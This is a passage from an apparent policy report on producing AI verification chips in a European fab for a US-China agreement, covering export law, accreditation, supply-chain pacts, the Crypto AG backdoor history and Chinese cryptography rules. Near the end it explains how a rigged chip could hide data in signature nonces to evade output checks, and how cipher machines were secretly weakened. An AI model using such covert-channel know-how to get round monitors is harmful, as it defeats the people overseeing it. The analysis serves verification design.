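If both governments wanted the chips, the obvious solution would be an American export licence, or a new exception covering every chip made under the agreement. American export rules already contain a similar exception for equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom, its European counterpart, use for official nuclear safeguards work, provided the agencies keep control of it. A joint US-Chinese body might likewise own the verification chips and install them in data centres without selling them to the operators. The new exception would have to cover Huawei and the other listed companies explicitly, because exceptions normally exclude them.

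China would still have reason to worry, because the Commerce Department could withdraw such an exception. In 2025 the department withdrew a standing permission that had let TSMC's plant in Nanjing receive American equipment without individual licences. A commitment in an act of Congress or a ratified treaty would be harder to reverse, though a later Congress could still override it.

Washington can also put pressure on the fab directly, because the fab needs American spare parts, software updates and service engineers. The Commerce Department could require licences for those too. It can fine companies that break its rules, as it fined GlobalFoundries in 2024 over shipments to a Chinese company on its Entity List. A European government could order its fab to deliver the chips anyway, but a fab that obeyed would risk losing the suppliers that keep its machines running.

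China would therefore need more than a valid licence. It would want deliveries early in the agreement, spare chips stored outside American control and, ideally, a second supplier whose machines and software did not depend on the United States. Almost no European production line would meet that last condition, so European fabs seem unable to offer China full independence from American export law.

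### Would American agencies rely on the chips?

The US defence department's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits trusted chip suppliers for particular steps, including design, mask making, wafer processing, packaging and testing. An accredited supplier must account for each chip as it moves between steps, protect it from tampering and reverse engineering, and guard against interruptions in supply. Accreditation for one step does not cover the others, so a chip from an accredited fab can lose its trusted status at an unaccredited packaging plant.

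Suppliers also need a facility clearance, the government's approval for a company to do classified work. Key managers need personal security clearances, and a company with foreign owners must limit their influence over sensitive work. Foreign-owned companies can still be accredited: an Abu Dhabi state fund owns most of GlobalFoundries, which has accredited plants in the United States.

Location is the greater obstacle for Europe. Under American rules, only companies organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories can receive facility clearances. A plant in Dresden therefore cannot qualify, whoever owns it. To extend the scheme to Europe, the United States would have to change the rules or accept a European government's clearance as equivalent. It could conceivably do the latter, because it already has arrangements with Germany for protecting each other's classified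 information and recognising security clearances.

But seeking full accreditation would probably be a mistake. The defence department requires accredited suppliers for custom chips made for its military systems, and a verification chip in a civilian data centre is not one. Accreditation is also meant to assure the United States that hostile states have no access to the production of its chips, while a treaty fab would have to give Chinese inspectors some access. If the fab's managers held clearances that tied them to American security agencies, Beijing would have good reason to suspect them, which could make the chip less acceptable to China.

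Washington could also rely less on the factory's status and more on evidence about the chips. The defence department has been moving this way because its accredited fabs cannot make the most advanced processors. It has looked for ways to use commercial factories while collecting data during design, production and testing. A 2019 law also requires the department to set security standards for the chips it buys, and allows several levels of trust. The department must consider, among other factors, where the chip is made, who owns the company and who works there. Under such standards, a European location could count against a fab without automatically excluding it.

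For verification chips, this approach would use much of the evidence that joint inspection could provide, including sealed masks, wafer counts and chips drawn at random for destruction. American agencies would probably demand more for their own use, such as vetting the design software and licensed circuit blocks, keeping packaging out of China, and knowing which employees could alter masks or test programs. They would also want the right to reject a batch without revealing how they found the fault. China could reasonably ask for the same right, so the agreement would need a way to stop either side from using rejections to delay verification.

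How much the United States demanded would depend on what the chip was used for. It could plausibly rely on a European fab for the processors in a third party's cluster long before it accepted a European fab as the sole source of guarantee processors.

### Pax Silica

A European host would also have to consider its place in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition meant to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the coalition had seven founding signatories in December 2025, with Britain the only European one, and 25 by August 2026.

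Most of the European expansion came by June. The Netherlands had attended the launch but held off signing because it wanted to move together with its European partners, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. It signed on June 23, and the European Commission joined the same day. The Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). That week an American official also named Germany among the new signatories, as IANS reported in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, adds Greece, Finland and Sweden, while Vargas (2026), in *The Chip Enclosure*, also includes Italy. France was one of the coalition's loudest critics, but the EU's signature makes it hard for any member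 state to claim to be wholly outside it.

Signing the declaration does little to change what a fab may export. Tao reports that the Commission gave assurances that the declaration is a political statement, with no legal force and no role in the EU's internal decisions. It also doesn't exempt a fab from American licences or give it trusted-supplier status. Members can also resist Washington. The Dutch trade minister went there to sign, but his main purpose was to lobby against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States stop the Dutch company ASML from selling and servicing some of its older chipmaking machines in China. Gore-Langton reported in June that the bill had cleared a committee but not the full Congress.

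Membership would probably help a host somewhat in Washington, but a technically convincing inspection plan would matter far more. Officials would find it easier to defend a licence or a joint security arrangement to Congress if the host were a member, and staying out might invite awkward questions.

Beijing would hold membership against a host, though perhaps less than the criticism in Chinese media suggests. A Fudan University scholar told Tao that the initiative could expose Europe to American extraterritorial restrictions on chips and AI equipment. But those restrictions already apply to a German fab through its machines and design software, whether or not Germany signs a declaration. The whole EU has also joined, so membership does little to distinguish one possible EU host from another.

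A newer agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, could matter more. The United States and nine partners signed it on November 15, 2026, committing to coordinate the protection of AI technology and infrastructure. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) notes that the text does not name China but addresses economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. Britain was again the only European signatory. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on November 16 that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, but it is not clear whether they did.

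*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle". The declaration need not prevent a signatory from delivering verification chips to China, because a transfer approved by both Washington and Beijing is unlikely to count as unauthorised. But Chinese officials would have to trust a host that had recently promised the United States to help protect AI technology from unauthorised transfer. If Germany has not yet signed and wants to remain a possible host, it would do well to first secure a written exception for verification equipment.

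## What would European and German law allow?

A chip shipped from Dresden to China must satisfy European export law even if it has an American licence. The main European law is the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821). Exporters need permission to send any of the more than 1,800 items on its common control list out of the EU. European and American officials apply their rules separately, so either can stop a shipment the other has approved.

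The same order of 10,000 chips for a Chinese data centre would fill only about nine wafers. Whether the fab needs a European licence for them depends mainly on how the chips use cryptography.

### Is a verification chip on the list?

The entry most likely to cover the chip is 5A002, for equipment that uses cryptography to keep data confidential. The EU and the United States both took its wording from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, so a chip that only hashes and signs should fall outside the European entry as it does the American one. Holding a secret key should not change that, because the entry also excludes key management for signatures, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Cryptography for Data Confidentiality*.

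A guarantee processor that uses encryption would probably need a licence. The list exempts some mass-market encryption products, but only if the public can freely buy them, and treaty chips would not be sold to the public.

The fab would also have to check the entries for electronics, which have grown quickly. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) describes new entries for certain integrated circuits and specialised electron microscopes. Another update, which took effect on November 20, 2026, added more integrated circuits and some information-security libraries, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the German software company AEB. The 2025 additions were aimed mainly at advanced computing and quantum technology, so a small 28 nm security chip would probably remain unlisted. The fab could ask Germany's export office, BAFA, for a formal ruling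 before the two governments settled the design.

An unlisted chip can still need a licence under the regulation's "catch-all" clauses. BAFA can demand one by telling the exporter that the goods may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces the narrow definition of military use, which essentially covers building the goods into military equipment or using them to produce or maintain it. A chip on a network cable in a commercial data centre is not used in either of these ways.

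It is also unclear whether China counts as a country under an arms embargo. The regulation recognises embargoes that the EU's Council, the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe or the UN Security Council has imposed by a formal act. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. Read literally, the definition excludes this embargo, though a government that wanted to stop the shipment might argue otherwise. Another clause, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, applies to every destination and could affect chips for a data centre that simulated nuclear warheads.

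An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authorities. In some member states, an exporter also needs a licence if it only has grounds to suspect such a use. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists Italy among these states but not Germany or France, so a fab in Italy would have to be a little more careful about its customers than one in Dresden.

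A traffic recorder might also look like surveillance equipment. The regulation has a separate catch-all control for unlisted goods specially designed for covert surveillance of people, which applies if the buyer might use them for repression. A recorder that openly monitors AI servers and sends out only hashes does not fit that description. It would be harder to argue that a recorder storing readable traffic falls outside the control, particularly if the data centre also ran chatbots or email for the public.

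### Getting a licence for China

If the chip is on the list, the rules for exporting it to the United States and to China differ sharply. The EU's general export authorisations let exporters send certain goods to certain countries without applying each time. One of them covers most listed goods going to the United States and nine other close partners, so the fab could supply American data centres after little more than a notification.

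No general authorisation fits the Chinese order. The authorisation for encryption products, in the annex to the EU regulation, expressly excludes China, Hong Kong and Macao. Another covers China only for trade fairs, and the exporter must bring the goods back within 120 days. The telecommunications authorisation includes China but covers other kinds of equipment. An authorisation for repairs and replacements might help with failed chips, but it does not allow replacements with new functions, so it could not cover a redesign.

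The fab would therefore need an individual licence from BAFA. It would have to identify the end user and normally supply a statement of what the chips were for. BAFA would weigh Germany's treaty commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, and the risk that someone would divert the goods. That risk should be low for a treaty chip, because both governments would know its serial number and where it was supposed to be. The agency refers politically sensitive cases to the federal government, so ministers would probably decide.

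European governments license a lot of trade with China. China was the largest destination for individual licences in 2024, with €9.6 billion or 36% of their value, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Information-security products accounted for €5.5 billion of individual licences to all destinations. Member states issued 18,549 individual licences that year and reported 487 denials. The low number of denials is encouraging but may overstate how willing governments are to approve exports, since exporters often don't apply when they expect a refusal.

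Duration is a bigger problem. An individual licence normally lasts up to two years. A large-project authorisation can last four years, or longer if the project justifies it, and can cover several Chinese sites. But BAFA can suspend or revoke any licence it has granted, so China would depend on the continuing goodwill of the German government as well as the US government.

Packaging could require another licence. Sending wafers of an encrypting chip to Malaysia for packaging would already be an export, and the encryption authorisation excludes Malaysia too. Packaging in Europe would avoid that licence and make joint supervision easier.

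The export licence might not come from Germany. The exporter's home state decides, and the exporter is normally the company that holds the contract with the foreign buyer. If a Dutch design company owned the chips and sold them to the Chinese operator, it would apply in the Netherlands. Dutch officials would then have to consult Germany, where the chips were, and a German objection within ten working days would be binding. Selling through a company in a more permissive member state would therefore not avoid a German veto. If a joint US-Chinese body owned the chips, the exporter would be its European contract partner, probably the fab.

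### Sending files instead of chips

American and Chinese engineers would want design files and test results long before they received any chips. Under the regulation, emailing controlled technology to China counts as an export, as does putting it on a server that someone in China can open or describing it in enough detail over the telephone. The chip's function again matters most, because the list generally covers the technology for an item only if it covers the item itself.

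| What goes to China | Main rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Published design files | Exemption for information in the public domain | No licence |
| Unpublished design of a chip that only hashes and signs | No obvious list entry | No licence |
| Unpublished design of a chip that encrypts data | EU list, encryption technology | Individual licence |
| Process design kit for a 28 nm process | Exempt unless it includes libraries for certain controlled chips | Usually no licence |
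| Pass-or-fail test results | They reveal little about how to make the chip | Usually no licence |
| Software that reconstructs a chip's layout from microscope images | German national list | Licence from BAFA |

The last row complicates a scheme that relies on inspection, because it covers tools that a Chinese laboratory might want for checking a sample of chips in China. Germany's national list includes software that aligns electron-microscope images of a chip's layers and turns them back into a layout or circuit diagram. It also includes microscopes that meet several conditions together, including images of more than 200 million pixels and a stage that a laser system positions to within 30 nm. China could use its own equipment, or its inspectors could work in a shared laboratory in Germany.

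A shared laboratory would raise fewer difficulties under European law than under American law. Training a Chinese inspector in Dresden can count as technical assistance, but assistance with listed goods needs a licence only if it is linked to one of the weapons or military uses in the catch-all clause. The inspector would need a licence to take controlled files home on a laptop, because that would be an export.

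Germany's list also restricts technology for gate-all-around transistors, which the most advanced chip factories use, and for chips that work near absolute zero. Neither entry affects 28 nm production in Dresden. The Netherlands mainly restricts chipmaking machines. In September 2023 it began to require export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print very fine patterns through a film of water. It added older immersion models a year later and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. These controls would not block the export of a finished chip either, but they would matter if China asked for a matching production line on its own soil as a second source.

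The EU regularly publishes a compilation of its member states' national control lists, most recently in July 2026. Once an item appears there, other member states can require a licence to export it, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). They must first tell the exporter that the goods may be for a use that threatens public security or human rights. A new French or Dutch entry for security chips could therefore give Germany grounds to stop a shipment without changing German law.

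### What a treaty exemption would need

The European Commission updates the common list by delegated act, normally to match decisions by Wassenaar and similar groups. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object, normally within two months. Russia belongs to Wassenaar and had blocked new entries there, so in November 2025 the EU added some items without a formal Wassenaar decision. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that this was a change of policy.

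This procedure could also help a treaty, but probably not one that only the United States and China had signed. The regulation allows the Commission to amend the list to reflect commitments that EU members have accepted, including through treaties they have ratified. Germany and its partners would therefore need commitments of their own. A short protocol on supplying verification equipment might be enough, if European states joined it.

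A new EU-wide authorisation only for treaty chips would apparently require Parliament and the Council to amend the regulation. The Commission could more easily add China to the existing encryption authorisation, since it may add destinations by delegated act. But that would also allow exports of many ordinary encryption products to China, and few governments would accept that. It would still not cover every verification chip, because the authorisation excludes most products whose main function is information security.

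Germany could act sooner by issuing a national general authorisation for registered verification chips going to agreed sites. Any exporter based in Germany could use it, so the permission would not depend on one fab. But Germany could also withdraw the authorisation, so China would presumably want a binding promise to keep it in force, advance notice of any suspension, and enough spare chips already in China to last through the notice period.

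The rules might change before anyone needed the exemption. The Commission has begun a full review of the regulation that includes surveys and interviews of companies, according to PwC Deutschland's *EU Commission* (2026). Governments that want a verification exemption could propose it during that review, before they had to defend a particular shipment to China.

### Could a chip shortage push treaty work aside?

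A licence is of little use if the fab has to make something else, and the European Chips Act of 2023 gives the EU some power over production at factories that receive public support. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), from the European electronics association AENEAS, credits the act with helping to mobilise more than €52 billion in public and private investment.

The act created two kinds of status for factories that bring something new to Europe. An "integrated production facility" may make mainly its owner's chips, while an "open EU foundry" must offer a substantial part of its capacity to outside customers. Either status brings faster permits and makes it easier to justify state aid, though the Commission approves the aid separately. In return, the factory must accept priority orders in a crisis. The Commission has also written this duty into some aid approvals.

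The power is meant for severe shortages that threaten essential services. The Council must first declare a crisis, on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission can then order a factory to put chips for sectors such as health, energy or transport ahead of its other work, at a fair price. The order overrides existing contracts, and the factory is not liable to customers for the resulting delays. The EU does not appear to have used this power yet.

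A verification contract would have no automatic protection from priority orders. The risk is modest, because the programme would need few wafers and the fab could stockpile them. It would be greatest if a shortage coincided with an urgent redesign. Germany could ask the Commission in advance to exempt the programme's wafers from any priority order, arguing that delaying them would free very little capacity for other customers.

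The EU can also restrict exports during a shortage under its general trade rules. It did so with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, when Italy stopped a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia. A similar measure on chips could hold up finished verification chips even if BAFA had already licensed them, so the exemption should cover emergency trade measures too.

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the Chips Act on June 3, 2026. The *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026) aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and support advanced production. According to Brans's *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe's Semiconductor Strategy* (2026), the first act concentrated on building factories, while the new one pays more attention to demand, chip design and growing companies. The new act would also give officials a clearer view of supply chains. The *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from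 SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association, mentions additional measures to reduce risks and respond to crises in highly critical sectors. A host fab could therefore face more intervention under the new act.

The proposal's funding depends on unfinished talks over the EU budget for 2028–34, and both Parliament and the member states must approve the text, according to Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*. The proposal still appears to be at an early stage in December 2026, since the timetable in EPP-CoR's *Chips Act 2.0*, from a political group in the EU's advisory Committee of the Regions, scheduled that committee's opinion for December 2–3. Negotiators who want protection for treaty production still have time to ask for it. Until the new act passes, the 2023 rules remain in force.

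### Could China own part of the fab?

Germany's handling of Elmos suggests that it would not allow a Chinese shareholding in the fab. Such a stake could help reassure Beijing by bringing a seat on the board and a view of the fab's decisions. Elmos, a maker of car chips, agreed in December 2021 to sell its Dortmund fab for about €85 million to Silex, a Swedish subsidiary of the Chinese company Sai MicroElectronics. Officials at first indicated that they would approve the sale, but the German cabinet prohibited it in November 2022 as a threat to public order and security.

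The government was worried about losing production capacity and know-how to a Chinese owner, not about protecting a lead in advanced chips, since the fab was small and its technology old. Elmos later sold the same fab to Littelfuse, an American company, for about €93 million. Chinese officials could fairly conclude that Berlin treats American and Chinese owners differently.

German rules require non-EU investors to report buying 20% or more of a chipmaker's voting rights. The government can also examine smaller stakes if they come with unusual influence, such as extra board seats. A small holding of ordinary shares might pass, but it would give China almost no control. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 on new rules that would require every member state to screen chip investments, so moving to another EU country would probably not help.

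China would do better to seek rights under the agreement than shares in the company. These could include rights to inspect certain batches, receive agreed quantities and object to a change of owner. Inspection and delivery rights would probably fall outside investment screening, because China would not be acquiring any part of the fab. They would also be easier to balance between the two countries, since the United States could receive the same rights.

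### What could the EU do if Washington or Beijing applied pressure?

The EU has two laws against foreign pressure, but neither could guarantee deliveries. The older one, the blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies to obey certain foreign laws. It also bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The statute applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which has consisted of American measures on Cuba and Iran. American export rules on chips are not listed, so the statute does not currently stop a Dresden fab from refusing a Chinese order that Washington forbids.

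The Commission could propose to add those rules, but that might leave the fab worse off, because it would face German penalties for obeying the American rules and American penalties for breaking them. European companies faced this in 2018, when the EU extended the statute to renewed American sanctions on Iran, and many left Iran anyway because they could not risk their American business. Telekom Deutschland ended its contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a company may have to prove it had another reason for leaving, but also that courts must consider whether forcing it to stay would do disproportionate harm. A fab that could not run without American spare parts would have a strong argument for an exemption.

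The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, targets foreign governments instead. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, export controls, or limits on investment and public contracts. The instrument could apply if Beijing cut off minerals to make Germany drop inspections, or if Washington threatened tariffs to make Germany refuse a licence. A routine American decision under US export law would be harder to call coercion.

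The EU appears never to have formally used the instrument, and the reasons are political. France called for its use in January 2026, when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but he withdrew the threat before the EU had acted. On July 24, 2026, China barred its exporters from sending dual-use goods to 14 European entities, as Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026) records, and the EU does not appear to have formally used the instrument in that case either.

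It is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. That decision needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates. A fab could run out of spare parts or materials in the meantime, so the host government would need to stockpile both before the first delivery to China.

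## Would Beijing believe a chip made in Europe?

Licences and spare parts would not help if Chinese officials believed that a Western intelligence service had tampered with the chip. They have a good historical reason to suspect it. For almost half a century, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly owned a Swiss company that sold security equipment to governments. For more than twenty of those years, it shared ownership with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

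### Crypto AG

The company was Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines near Zug. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reconstructs the operation from an internal CIA history and a parallel German account. The two agencies bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and shares that named no holder. The BND sold its stake to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. More than 120 countries used the equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several NATO members. At times, messages encrypted with it made up about 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded.

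American influence began well before the purchase. Boris Hagelin, the founder, agreed in 1951 to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The National Security Archive (2020) describes papers documenting his cooperation with the American cryptologist William Friedman. An NSA analyst later realised that a circuit could produce characters that looked random but repeated often enough for the agency to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto released its first all-electronic machine, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The company made secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. Hiding a repeating pattern in this way would also work on a verification chip's random-number generator.

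Rumours circulated for decades. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. A German intelligence expert quoted in DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* considered the arrest one reason the BND withdrew. In 1994 Swiss federal police questioned Bühler and 20 others but could not establish who owned the company. The full story came out only in February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published it.

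The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, then investigated. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the owners since autumn 1993. The service told the police it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. Later, with American consent, it used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages, and did not inform any defence minister until 2019. A host government's promise may therefore be worthless even if the ministers who make it are sincere.

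The BND's role is the most awkward part for a fab in Saxony, because the German government that would license the chips and protect the fab also runs the agency that once helped to sell rigged machines. The German company Siemens also took part, advising Crypto in return for 5% of Crypto's sales. Crypto's managers led employees to believe that the suspicious designs came from Siemens. In the 1990s Siemens built the Dresden chip plant that now belongs to Infineon. This history doesn't suggest that today's factories are compromised, but a Chinese security official would have to consider it in a risk assessment.

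Choosing another European country would not remove the problem. Miller reports that French intelligence offered to buy Crypto together with the Germans in 1967, and that Swedish intelligence put forward the mathematician who later designed its subtler weaknesses. Britain, Sweden, Switzerland and Israel either knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. Neutrality offers little reassurance because, as the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation pointed out, a neutral image makes a company useful as cover. In 2020 Swiss law still allowed the country's intelligence service to use a Swiss company together with a foreign service.

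China never bought from Crypto, which Miller attributes to well-founded suspicion of the company's Western ties. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that their distrust protected them.

### What Crypto's customers could not check

Crypto's customers bought finished machines and did not help design or produce them. Under a treaty, Chinese engineers could read the whole design, watch the masks and wafers, and choose chips for destructive inspection. The Crypto case offers some evidence that this kind of access helps. Two of the company's engineers, who did not know who owned it, tested its devices around 1980. They became convinced that they could break the code by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message.

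The agencies responded by making the flaws harder to find. They wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that Crypto could blame on human error if anyone noticed. Examining a finished machine could then prove little. In 1982, Swiss army specialists obtained a suspect device from a neighbouring country and found that its circuits did not match the manual, but they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. Chinese laboratories would face the same difficulty if they received only sealed chips and a data sheet.

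Switzerland's own experience was better. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because the authorities could check the devices and influence their design. The company had other reasons to treat its host well, so it is hard to tell how much this access mattered. Another Swiss manufacturer did sell insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. The committee concluded that Switzerland could be sure of secure encryption only if domestic companies developed and made it, and Beijing has reached much the same view about China.

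### What Chinese authorities have said about foreign chips

On July 21, 2025, China's Ministry of State Security warned of backdoors in foreign chips, smart devices and software (Trivium China, *State security warns of "backdoors" in foreign tech products*, 2025). Its advice included using Chinese chips and operating systems (ABS News Service, *China Warns of Security Risks from Bad Actor 'Back Doors'*, 2025).

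Ten days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and American experts who reportedly considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, according to Ma's *Nvidia responds to security summoning* (2025) in the state-owned China Daily.

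The regulator's published case rested on what American politicians wanted and what experts thought possible, and described no flaw that Chinese engineers had found in an H20. The concern about American politicians had some basis, because a bill introduced in the US Senate that May would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill also provided for a study of further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance.

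This is a serious difficulty for a verification chip, which might openly do what the H20 allegedly did in secret. A signing chip can prove its location, and the strongest flexHEG design can permanently disable an accelerator. China could accept such functions more easily under a treaty, because it would have agreed to them and American data centres would carry the same chips. Even so, Beijing would probably accept a chip that only records and signs much more readily than one that can switch off Chinese computers.

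In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20 chip, most strongly for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Many Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's products. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia processors. Some were only plans, but the buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments. Official suspicion does not always stop purchases, but it would matter more for a verification chip because the national security agencies would have to approve it.

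The most recent Chinese statements are mainly about access to American chips. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). Days later the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American limits on remote access to AI chips (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) expected American pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips. A faster move would make it harder to argue for any foreign chip, even one that Washington wanted China to have.

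### Could the chip meet China's cryptography rules?

China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, separates the cryptography that protects state secrets from "commercial" cryptography, which covers everything else. The state controls the cryptography for state secrets so tightly that a European chip would have almost no chance of being used in a data centre that handled them. An ordinary AI data centre would come under the commercial rules, which the government revised in 2023.

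Certification of commercial products is usually voluntary. But operators of critical information infrastructure, which could include large AI data centres, must use certified products wherever the law requires cryptography. The national cryptography authority must also have approved the algorithms. A purchase that might affect national security needs a separate review. In practice, these rules favour China's own algorithms and standards.

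| Function | Usual American choice | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing traffic | SHA-256 | SM3 |
| Signing reports | ECDSA | SM2 |
| Encrypting data | AES | SM4 |
| Security module in a computer | Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) |

A security module is a small chip that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. An industry group led mainly by American companies created the TPM standard for these chips, and China published its own alternative in 2007. The newer TPM standard allows Chinese algorithms, so the two standards are now closer.

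A European fab could make a chip that supported both columns of the table. The Chinese algorithms are public, and international standards include them. OpenTitan, the open design mentioned earlier, has a programmable processor for signatures, so adding SM2 might need only new software. Hashing data-centre traffic with SM3 would need an extra circuit, but a small one on a 28 nm chip. The chip could hash the traffic and sign each report under both systems, and a report would count only if both signatures were valid. Breaking the mathematics of one system would then not be enough to forge a report, though someone who extracted both keys from the chip could still forge one.

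Certification would be more delicate than design. A Chinese laboratory tests samples, inspectors visit the place of production, and the certificate lasts five years. A fab that had already accepted joint supervision could probably accept these visits too. American officials might worry about what the laboratory learned, because Chinese rules require makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days. They might also worry that Beijing could block replacement chips by refusing to renew the certificate. The treaty would therefore need to specify the tests in advance and keep existing certificates valid during a dispute. Beijing could also exempt treaty chips from certification, so Chinese law is unlikely to block the arrangement if the security agencies are satisfied.

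### Europe as a go-between

Chinese companies already buy European chips in large numbers for cars, phones and factories, but a hidden function in most of these would do far less damage than one in a verification chip. Bank cards are a closer comparison, and China accepted European chips in them at first. The Dutch company NXP supplied many of the chips for China's early chip-based cards, but Chinese banks moved towards domestic chips that used Chinese algorithms once China had them.

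European governments have sometimes sided with Beijing against Washington. In 2015 Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined the Chinese-founded Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank despite American objections. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese national research centre for industrial control security, ran a headline saying that the EU was assessing American AI export controls and wanted no discrimination against partners. CSIS expects some buyers to see chips from France, Germany or the Netherlands as less politically encumbered than American ones. But this American forecast about world markets does not establish what Chinese security officials think, and Europe's participation in Pax Silica gives those officials a reason to disagree.

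In Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for research on ways to verify AI safety claims, potentially including those made by other states. Their statement did not propose a European chip, and Chinese officials do not appear to have proposed one or named Europe as an intermediary for checking an AI agreement.

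China has shown more interest in an institution of its own. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and was hurrying to set it up in June 2026, having provisionally chosen Shanghai for the headquarters, according to the same Chinese bulletin. Beijing might therefore prefer an international body in Shanghai to a European one, and treat a European fab only as a contractor. A European state could still host the jointly checked data centre described earlier. It would not need to claim impartiality, because both sides could inspect the code "down to the byte" (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*).

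### Conditions Beijing could reasonably set

China has published no conditions for a European verification chip. The conditions below are inferences from the Crypto case, Chinese law and the dispute over the H20.

| Possible condition | Reason for it | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A published design, Chinese observers at the fab and chips drawn at random for destruction | Tests of a finished Crypto machine settled nothing | Some changes to the manufacturing process |
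| Chinese algorithms alongside American ones | China's certification rules | Theft of both keys from one chip |
| One production run, divided at random between the two countries | Crypto made different versions for different customers | A backdoor that only one state can open |
| Disclosure of the fab's real owners, and a right to stop buying if they change | Shell companies hid Crypto's owners | Recruitment of individual employees |
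| No remote shutdown, and Chinese equipment that checks every outgoing message | Official complaints about the H20 | Information hidden inside valid signatures |

Dividing a single production run at random between the two countries would offer some protection, but it cannot replace inspection. If someone rigged 1,000 chips in a run of two million and each country received half the run, about 500 of the rigged chips would end up in the United States. This would deter anyone from planting crude flaws that others could exploit. It would be much less effective against a backdoor that opened only with a secret American key, because chips with that backdoor would pose little danger to American data centres.

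Beijing might also ask Germany to ban its intelligence services from involvement with the fab. A law with criminal penalties would make breaking the ban riskier, but the Swiss case shows how long an agency can hide such an operation from its own government. Checking what the chip sends would be more useful because it would not depend on German officials telling the truth.

That check would miss data hidden in the signatures themselves. SM2 and ECDSA both normally use a new random number for each signature, and a rigged chip could choose that number so that the signature carried a hidden message of up to about 256 bits. The signature would still pass as valid on Chinese equipment. China could limit the leak by restricting how often the chip signs. One report an hour, signed under both systems, could carry at most about 1,500 hidden bytes a day. That is far too little to leak a large AI model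 but enough to reveal a secret key, so Beijing would have good reason to insist that the chip hold no keys except those for its own reports.

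## How much pressure can China put on European chipmakers and their governments?

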